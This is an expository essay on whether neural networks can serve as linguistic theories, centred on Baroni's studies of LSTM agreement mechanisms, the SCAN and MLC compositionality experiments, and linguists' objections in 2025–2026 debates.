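The model based on word counts did about as well on nonsense sentences as one that always picks the more common form. The LSTM did far better, and in Italian it was not far behind native speakers on the same task. The English score is the least reliable because it comes from only 41 real sentences and their nonsense variants, and some of the originals were ambiguous ("if you have any questions or need/needs"). Networks that predicted ordinary text better also got agreement right more often, so the skill seems to be part of what makes a good language model.

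These results show that the networks learn something more abstract than familiar word sequences, but not how they do it. To find out, Yair Lakretz, Baroni and others disabled the 1,300 units of an English LSTM one at a time in a 2019 study. Only two were crucial for long-distance agreement. One kept track of a singular subject's grammatical number until the verb, and the other did the same for plural subjects. Other units stored the number of the latest noun, but only until the next noun.

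This mechanism implies an odd weakness. In Baroni's example, "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired," the long-range units store the singular number of "kid" until "is", so they can't also store the plural number of "dogs". At "like", the network has to rely on the short-range units, where the latest noun is "toy", so it should wrongly predict "likes". The inner verb, "like", should therefore be harder than the outer verb, "is", even though it is much closer to its subject.

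In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this on LSTMs trained on Italian and on 61 Italian students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported any violations. When the two grammatical subjects differed in number, the networks handled the outer verb well but fell below chance on the inner one. The students also missed more violations on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance.

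Baroni takes this as a sign that people, too, may track agreement with a small specialized mechanism. The study is a good example of the research he wants, because the prediction came from the network's internal workings and was counterintuitive. It is weaker as evidence about people, because other limits on memory could produce the same asymmetry, and Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network does not achieve genuine recursive processing of such sentences.

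The LSTM's behavior also conflicts with Baroni's definition of a grammar. Linguists usually attribute people's errors on nested sentences to memory rather than competence, so an idealized speaker would not make them. The LSTM partly succeeded as a model of how real people process sentences, but as a grammar of Italian it makes a false prediction about the inner verb.

### Baroni's criticisms and his conjecture

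Baroni mainly criticizes researchers in his own field for choosing their networks for the wrong reasons. At a 2018 workshop on analysing networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers dealt with LSTMs. Two years later, all nine relevant papers dealt with Transformers, and only two also included LSTMs for comparison. None of the nine gave a linguistic reason for choosing the Transformer, and the researchers studying grammar had followed the engineers. Baroni argues that linguists have little reason to take such work seriously as theory when the researchers change theories without comment.

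He also thinks the field spends too much effort checking that networks have learned patterns linguists already know. A useful theory should make predictions about patterns nobody has examined, and researchers need to know how the network produces its behaviour to get those predictions. The Lakretz studies took about four years, and by the end many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete. Baroni would like to see more studies at that pace.

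Baroni conjectures that networks and symbolic theories each suit different parts of language. Symbolic rules give an elegant account of recursion, as when one clause sits inside another. They do less well where knowledge of words is fuzzy. English speakers say "unhappy" but not "unsad", and a "book" can be heavy or badly argued. He expects networks to be better at such partly productive word formation and multiple meanings, at phrases whose meaning does not quite follow from their parts, and at changes of meaning over time.

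If he is right, the field's focus on agreement, including in his own best-known experiments, "might be misguided", as he says, because symbolic theories already handle agreement well. His conjecture is plausible, but the agreement studies cannot support it, because they test networks on the part of language where he expects them to add least. He also leaves open whether the final theory should be a network. Linguists might instead write a symbolic theory inspired by one that replaces trees with operations for storing and retrieving information.

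### Objections from linguists

In 2025 the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published a debate on whether language models threaten generative linguistics. Cristiano Chesi, a generative linguist at IUSS Pavia, wrote the opening article and later answered the replies. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, denies that the models refute the generative approach and thinks they support several of its intuitions. But he calls Baroni's view of networks as spaces of possible grammars "entirely reasonable". He compares an untrained architecture to the language acquisition device, Chomsky's name for whatever allows a child to learn a language. He complains that critics attack trained models instead of examining architectures, as they should.

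Almost everyone who replied to Chesi held that simulating language is different from explaining it. Luigi Rizzi and others argued that large language models are too opaque to count as theories. Chesi answered that a system can be opaque at one level and understandable at a lower one, and proposed comparing theories by measurable properties such as size.

The objection seems stronger against trained networks than against architectures. A description of the Transformer's design fits in a few pages, but a trained network's billions of weights explain nothing until researchers work out what they do, as the Lakretz group did for a handful of units. Baroni concedes that symbolic theories are easier to inspect, and counts on better methods of analysis to narrow the gap.

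Several replies repeated the objection that networks can approximate anything. Chesi points out that this objection would also rule out the rewriting rules of early generative grammar, which can carry out any computation unless linguists restrict them. Chomsky responded by looking for the right restrictions, and researchers can do the same with networks. The letter experiment supports Chesi. Architectures differ in what they learn from limited data, which matters more than what they could learn in principle.

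Languages that no human community speaks pose a harder problem for Baroni. In the generative tradition, a good general theory excludes "impossible" languages, such as one whose rules count words from the start of the sentence. Some of the 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article raised this objection to language models. Their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), cites a 2024 study they co-wrote with Julie Kallini and others, in which every impossible variant of English was harder for models to learn than English. It also cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

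Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases needed for language can be soft, so that a learner prefers some grammars without excluding the rest. The commentators Rawski and Heinz question this distinction, arguing that every learner has a fixed set of hypotheses it can compute. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this is trivially true, and that in large networks the preferences within the set matter more than its limits. If so, Baroni's phrase "space of possible grammars" is slightly misleading. An architecture would be a theory of which grammars are easy to learn, and linguists would have to test it by comparing how much data each grammar takes to learn.

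Philip Resnik doubts that similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a hard problem with many constraints probably has few solutions, so different systems may well converge on the same one. They cite the Lakretz study as a correct new prediction about people. That description is generous, because the network fell below chance where people did not.

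Their own claim is more modest than Baroni's. They treat language models as model systems, useful in the way laboratory animals are, and say that linguistic theory still offers the best account of human competence. They also take seriously the commentator McCoy's suggestion that networks may have learned the structures that generative linguists describe. If that is true, Baroni's division of labour would need revising, because symbolic theories and networks would be describing the same grammar at different levels.

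### Whether linguists are paying attention

When Baroni wrote the chapter, theoretical linguists were mostly ignoring this research. In May 2021 he went through the 514 citations of Linzen's 2016 agreement paper and found six from theoretical linguistics and four from computational agriculture. Three of the six were opinion pieces, including one by Linzen. Baroni also found no references to deep learning in 37 theoretical papers from the front page of LingBuzz, a linguistics preprint archive, or in the latest issues of three leading journals.

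Nobody appears to have repeated the count, but linguists are clearly no longer silent about language models. *Linguistic Inquiry*, one of those three journals, published an article in 2024 by Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Katzir on language models and the poverty of the stimulus. Prominent generative linguists took part in the Italian debate. Futrell and Mahowald describe healthy research with language models in many areas of linguistics.

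Much of the new attention is on whether the models matter at all, and fewer generative linguists use them to develop a theory. Chesi is an exception: he and his colleagues built a recurrent network with a component modeled on Merge, the operation that combines two elements into a phrase in current generative theory. The network barely reached the baseline on a standard grammar test, although its choices were consistent within each type of sentence, whether right or wrong. They entered it in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child receives. By Chesi's count, only two of the 29 accepted papers mentioned a generative approach.

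## Whether language use requires compositional rules

Subject-verb agreement is a matter of form, but an older dispute about neural networks concerns meaning, particularly how people understand sentences they have never heard before.

### Frege's principle and the challenge to networks

Linguists usually credit the principle of compositionality to the German logician Gottlob Frege, although he never stated it explicitly (Baroni, Bernardi and Zamparelli, *Frege in Space*, 2014). Around 1970 Richard Montague turned it into a method for calculating sentence meanings, which became the basis of formal semantics. The method works up through a sentence's grammatical structure, at each step treating one of two neighbouring parts as a function and applying it to the other. In "carnivorous plants digest slowly", "carnivorous" applies to "plants" and "slowly" to "digest", and then the two results combine.

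In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used compositionality to argue that neural networks are poor models of the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A rule for "X loves Y" explains this, because it applies to any pair of names, but a network that merely associates words could learn one sentence without the other. They argued that even a reliably systematic network would merely implement symbols and rules, as a computer's transistors implement a program, and psychologists would still need the symbols and rules to explain thought.

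### Adjectives as matrices

In 2014, Baroni kept Frege's principle and applied it to word vectors. Formal semanticists had good accounts of words like "every" and "and", but not of the thousands of nouns, verbs and adjectives whose meanings change with the words around them. Baroni and colleagues illustrate this change by quoting the philosopher Ran Lahav on "brown". A cow is brown if most of its surface is, while a crystal has to be brown all the way through. A table can be brown because someone painted it brown.

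Word vectors contain some of this information, but there has to be a way to combine them. Adding them gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same vector. Baroni and colleagues therefore represented nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. Their example uses invented numbers and two contexts, "runs" and "barks". The vector for "dog" is (1, 5), and the matrix for "old" is:

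| | Share of the noun's "runs" value | Share of the noun's "barks" value |
|---|---|---|
| New "runs" value | 0.5 | 0 |
| New "barks" value | 0.3 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix by the vector gives "old dog":

"runs" value = 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 0.5

"barks" value = 0.3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 5.3

An old dog therefore runs less than a dog in general and barks about as much. The effect of the matrix depends on the noun, which made the group hopeful about adjectives like "brown". A transitive verb needs a three-dimensional array. Multiplying it by the object's vector gives a matrix, and multiplying that matrix by the subject's vector gives the sentence's vector. Subject and object play different roles, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get different vectors.

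Baroni and Zamparelli had already shown in 2010 that a program could learn adjective matrices from text by comparing the vectors of nouns with those of phrases like "old dog". But the linguists still decided which words were functions and what they applied to. The program was systematic because they had built in the rules, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could have called it an implementation of their own theory.

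### Jumping twice

Ordinary neural networks have no such rules built in. To test whether networks would learn them, Lake and Baroni created SCAN, a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, with both actions repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on others.

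When the researchers picked the training commands at random, the networks got about 93% of the rest right even after seeing only 4% of the commands. In a harder test, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, along with every possible use of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network then carried out only 1.2% of the new commands containing "jump", and it failed on "jump twice" even though it had seen "jump" and "walk twice" in training.

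The networks did much better when the command that appeared in training only on its own was "turn left" rather than "jump". Lake and Baroni suggest this is because commands like "walk left" also involve a left turn, so that action appeared in many training contexts. The jump action appeared in training only in response to "jump".

A learner who has only seen "jump" alone might reasonably conclude that it doesn't combine with other words, so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" from other verbs should not have needed so many examples.

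In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake avoided the objection by using only familiar words. They trained a network on "around left" and many uses of "right", but never on "around right". It got 2.5% of the "around right" commands correct. Once they added "look around right" to the training, it handled "jump around right" almost perfectly. It could apply a pattern learned with one verb to another, but it could not work out the meaning of "around right" from "around" and "right".

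Dessì and Baroni (2019) then tried a convolutional network in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*. The table gives the percentage of test commands that the best network of each kind carried out correctly in these studies.

| What was new in the test | Recurrent | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection of commands | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8 | near 0 |
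| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 | near 100 |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2 | 69.2 |
| "Around" together with "right" | 2.5 | 56.7 |

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) had meanwhile raised recurrent networks' score for "jump" to 12.5% by tuning them better. They also warned that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

The convolutional network's scores are puzzling because guessing would give almost 0%, while a network that had learned the rules should get everything right. Dessì and Baroni found that the errors were spread fairly evenly across words. If the network had learned some rules and missed others, such as the one for "thrice", the errors would have clustered around particular words. The network could carry out "jump left after walk", but it left out the jump when given "jump left after run".

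### Productive without rules

In his review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, Baroni (2019) separates two abilities that linguists usually explain together. Productivity is the ability to handle an unlimited number of new expressions. Systematicity requires a rule to apply in the same way to everything of the right type. He concludes that modern networks are "extremely proficient at language, while indeed not being compositional".

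Baroni calls rules an extremely powerful way to generalize, but argues that they may not be the only way. He cites the linguist Charles Hockett's conjecture that early humans formed new expressions by blending whole ones inconsistently. He proposes studying networks as biologists study animal communication, to find out how else a system might handle language.

The conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the proficient networks were not the unsystematic ones. The networks that mastered agreement were trained on Wikipedia, while those that failed on "jump" were trained on a vocabulary of 13 words. Baroni acknowledges that there was no evidence yet on whether the agreement network had something like compositional rules.

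*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020), which Baroni co-wrote, provides a more direct example. In the study, pairs of networks invented their own codes. One network received an object with, for example, two attributes that could each take 100 values, and sent a three-symbol message from which the other network had to reconstruct the object. The pairs trained on 90% of the possible objects and were tested on the rest, which had familiar values in new combinations.

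The codes worked almost perfectly for new objects as long as the set of possible objects was large. Chaabouni, Baroni and colleagues therefore warn against using experiments with small sets of inputs to conclude that networks cannot generalize. They give the SCAN paper as an example, which casts some doubt on Baroni's own earlier result.

The researchers also measured how compositional the codes were. In an obviously compositional code, one position in the message might give an object's colour and another its shape. One of their three measures captures this:

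score = average over positions of [I(s, a₁) − I(s, a₂)] / H(s)

Here s is the symbol in a given position, I(s, a) is the information it provides about attribute a, and H(s) measures how much the symbol varies. The symbol is most informative about attribute a₁ and second most about a₂. The score is 1 if each position perfectly specializes in one attribute and 0 if every position is equally informative about its top two.

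Among codes that were more than 98% accurate on new objects, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. Of the 141 combinations of settings the researchers tried, only four showed a significant correlation between any of the three measures and accuracy on new objects.

In one of the more readable codes, for example, the third symbol alone identified the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone identified the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others raised the accuracy for the corresponding attribute to 100%. It resolved their ambiguities, much as the rest of a sentence does for a word like "bank".

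The measures only detect simple kinds of composition, so a low-scoring code might still follow a complicated rule. Compositionality also had benefits: 90% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on the measure described earlier were more than 80% accurate on new objects, and new networks learned the more compositional codes faster. However, Kharitonov and Baroni used hand-built languages the same year and concluded that learning speed is not tied to compositionality either.

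### Practice at learning new words

The SCAN paper had suggested that networks might become systematic if they were trained to learn many similar languages. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, implemented this idea with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They trained a small Transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network received some examples and had to respond to new instructions.

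For instance, an episode might show that "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "dax fep" means RED RED RED, and then ask for "wif fep". In the next episode, "fep" might be a colour. Memorizing what "fep" means doesn't help, so the network has to learn to infer the meanings of words from examples and combine them. After training, the researchers froze its weights and gave it a new grammar.

They gave the same grammar to 25 people, who saw 14 examples and answered ten questions. People's answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time. In many of their errors, they gave one colour for each word, as if "fep" were a colour too. The most systematic of ten trained networks got 100% of answers right when it gave its most probable answers, and 82.4% when its answers were drawn at random according to its probabilities.

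The similarity between 82.4% and 80.7% is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni gave the network humanlike wrong answers to 20% of the training questions to match the human error rate. Even with this training, 56.3% of the network's errors were one-colour-per-word errors, compared with 24.4% of people's.

They compared seven models by the probability each gave to people's answers. Some of these answers came from a second task, in which 29 other people guessed what instructions meant without seeing any examples. The scores are log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero are better.

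| Model | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Rules with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Transformer without practice episodes | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| MLC, trained only to copy examples | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| MLC, trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC, trained on both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

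When people had examples to learn from, a symbolic model with the right biases predicted their answers as well as standard MLC did. MLC had a clear advantage only on the guessing task, where it had trained on other participants' guesses and the symbolic model had no way to learn from them. So the results show that a network can match a rule-based account of human generalization, but they don't show that people lack rules.

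MLC scored 99.8% on "jump" and almost 100% on "around right", two SCAN tests that earlier networks had failed. But it got none of the longer action sequences right, and it failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni say the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that they have not tested it on the full complexity of natural language. They also say children do not learn through anything like these episodes.

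In a supplement to the paper, Lake and Baroni tried the task on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest available model. It got 58% right at best, and 14% when the examples and questions came in random order. Baroni said at the time that models like ChatGPT "still struggle with compositional generalization". These results are from 2023, and the model is now several generations old.

Later models are far more capable. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Writing working programs seems to require combining familiar operations in new ways. But this is indirect evidence about systematicity, and Millière and Buckner note that small changes to a task can still make a model's performance collapse. Running SCAN again would not help much, because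 its commands and answers have been online for years and may well be in the models' training data.

### What the 2023 result answers

Lake and Baroni say they have successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. One reply is that they trained the model to generalize. The copying model supports this, since it had the same design as MLC and saw the same examples but did not learn to generalize. Lake and Baroni agree that the ability came from the training data, not the architecture.

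Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why systematicity is a general feature of human thought. Showing that a network can become systematic does not explain why people always do. Lake and Baroni suggest that children, too, might improve through practice, since they get better at learning words as they grow. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from children. Lake and Baroni's experiment does refute the simpler claim that a standard network cannot generalize systematically.

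But the 2023 paper doesn't show how the network solves the task. MLC might have learned to store the meaning of "dax" in something like a variable and apply a function to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could then say that it merely implements symbols. Millière and Buckner argue that success on a task is only provisional evidence of an ability, and recommend combining careful behavioural tests with interventions inside the network. Lakretz and Baroni did this for grammatical agreement, but the 2023 paper compares only behaviour.

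Some semanticists think the focus on networks neglects what formal theories already explain. In *What ever happened to meaning?*, a 2026 commentary apparently aimed at Futrell and Mahowald, Goodale and Mascarenhas object to the dismissal of generative work on meaning and argue that formal compositional semantics is important for studying thought. *Frege in Space* gives some support to this view. "Lice on dogs" and "lice and dogs" differ by one word, but "on dogs" describes the lice, while "and" joins two separate things. Formal semantics explains what each word contributes, whereas a network may respond correctly to both phrases without providing such an explanation.

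Leonie Weissweiler and co-authors argued in 2025 that natural language is less rule-governed than these tests assume. Lahav's examples of "brown" fit this view, as does Baroni's view that networks may suit the less regular parts of language. But irregularity does not explain every failure. In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni also trained a small translation network on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", paired with the French "je suis daxiste". The network then translated only one of eight simple variations correctly, and its errors included "you are daxy", which is a regular English sentence.
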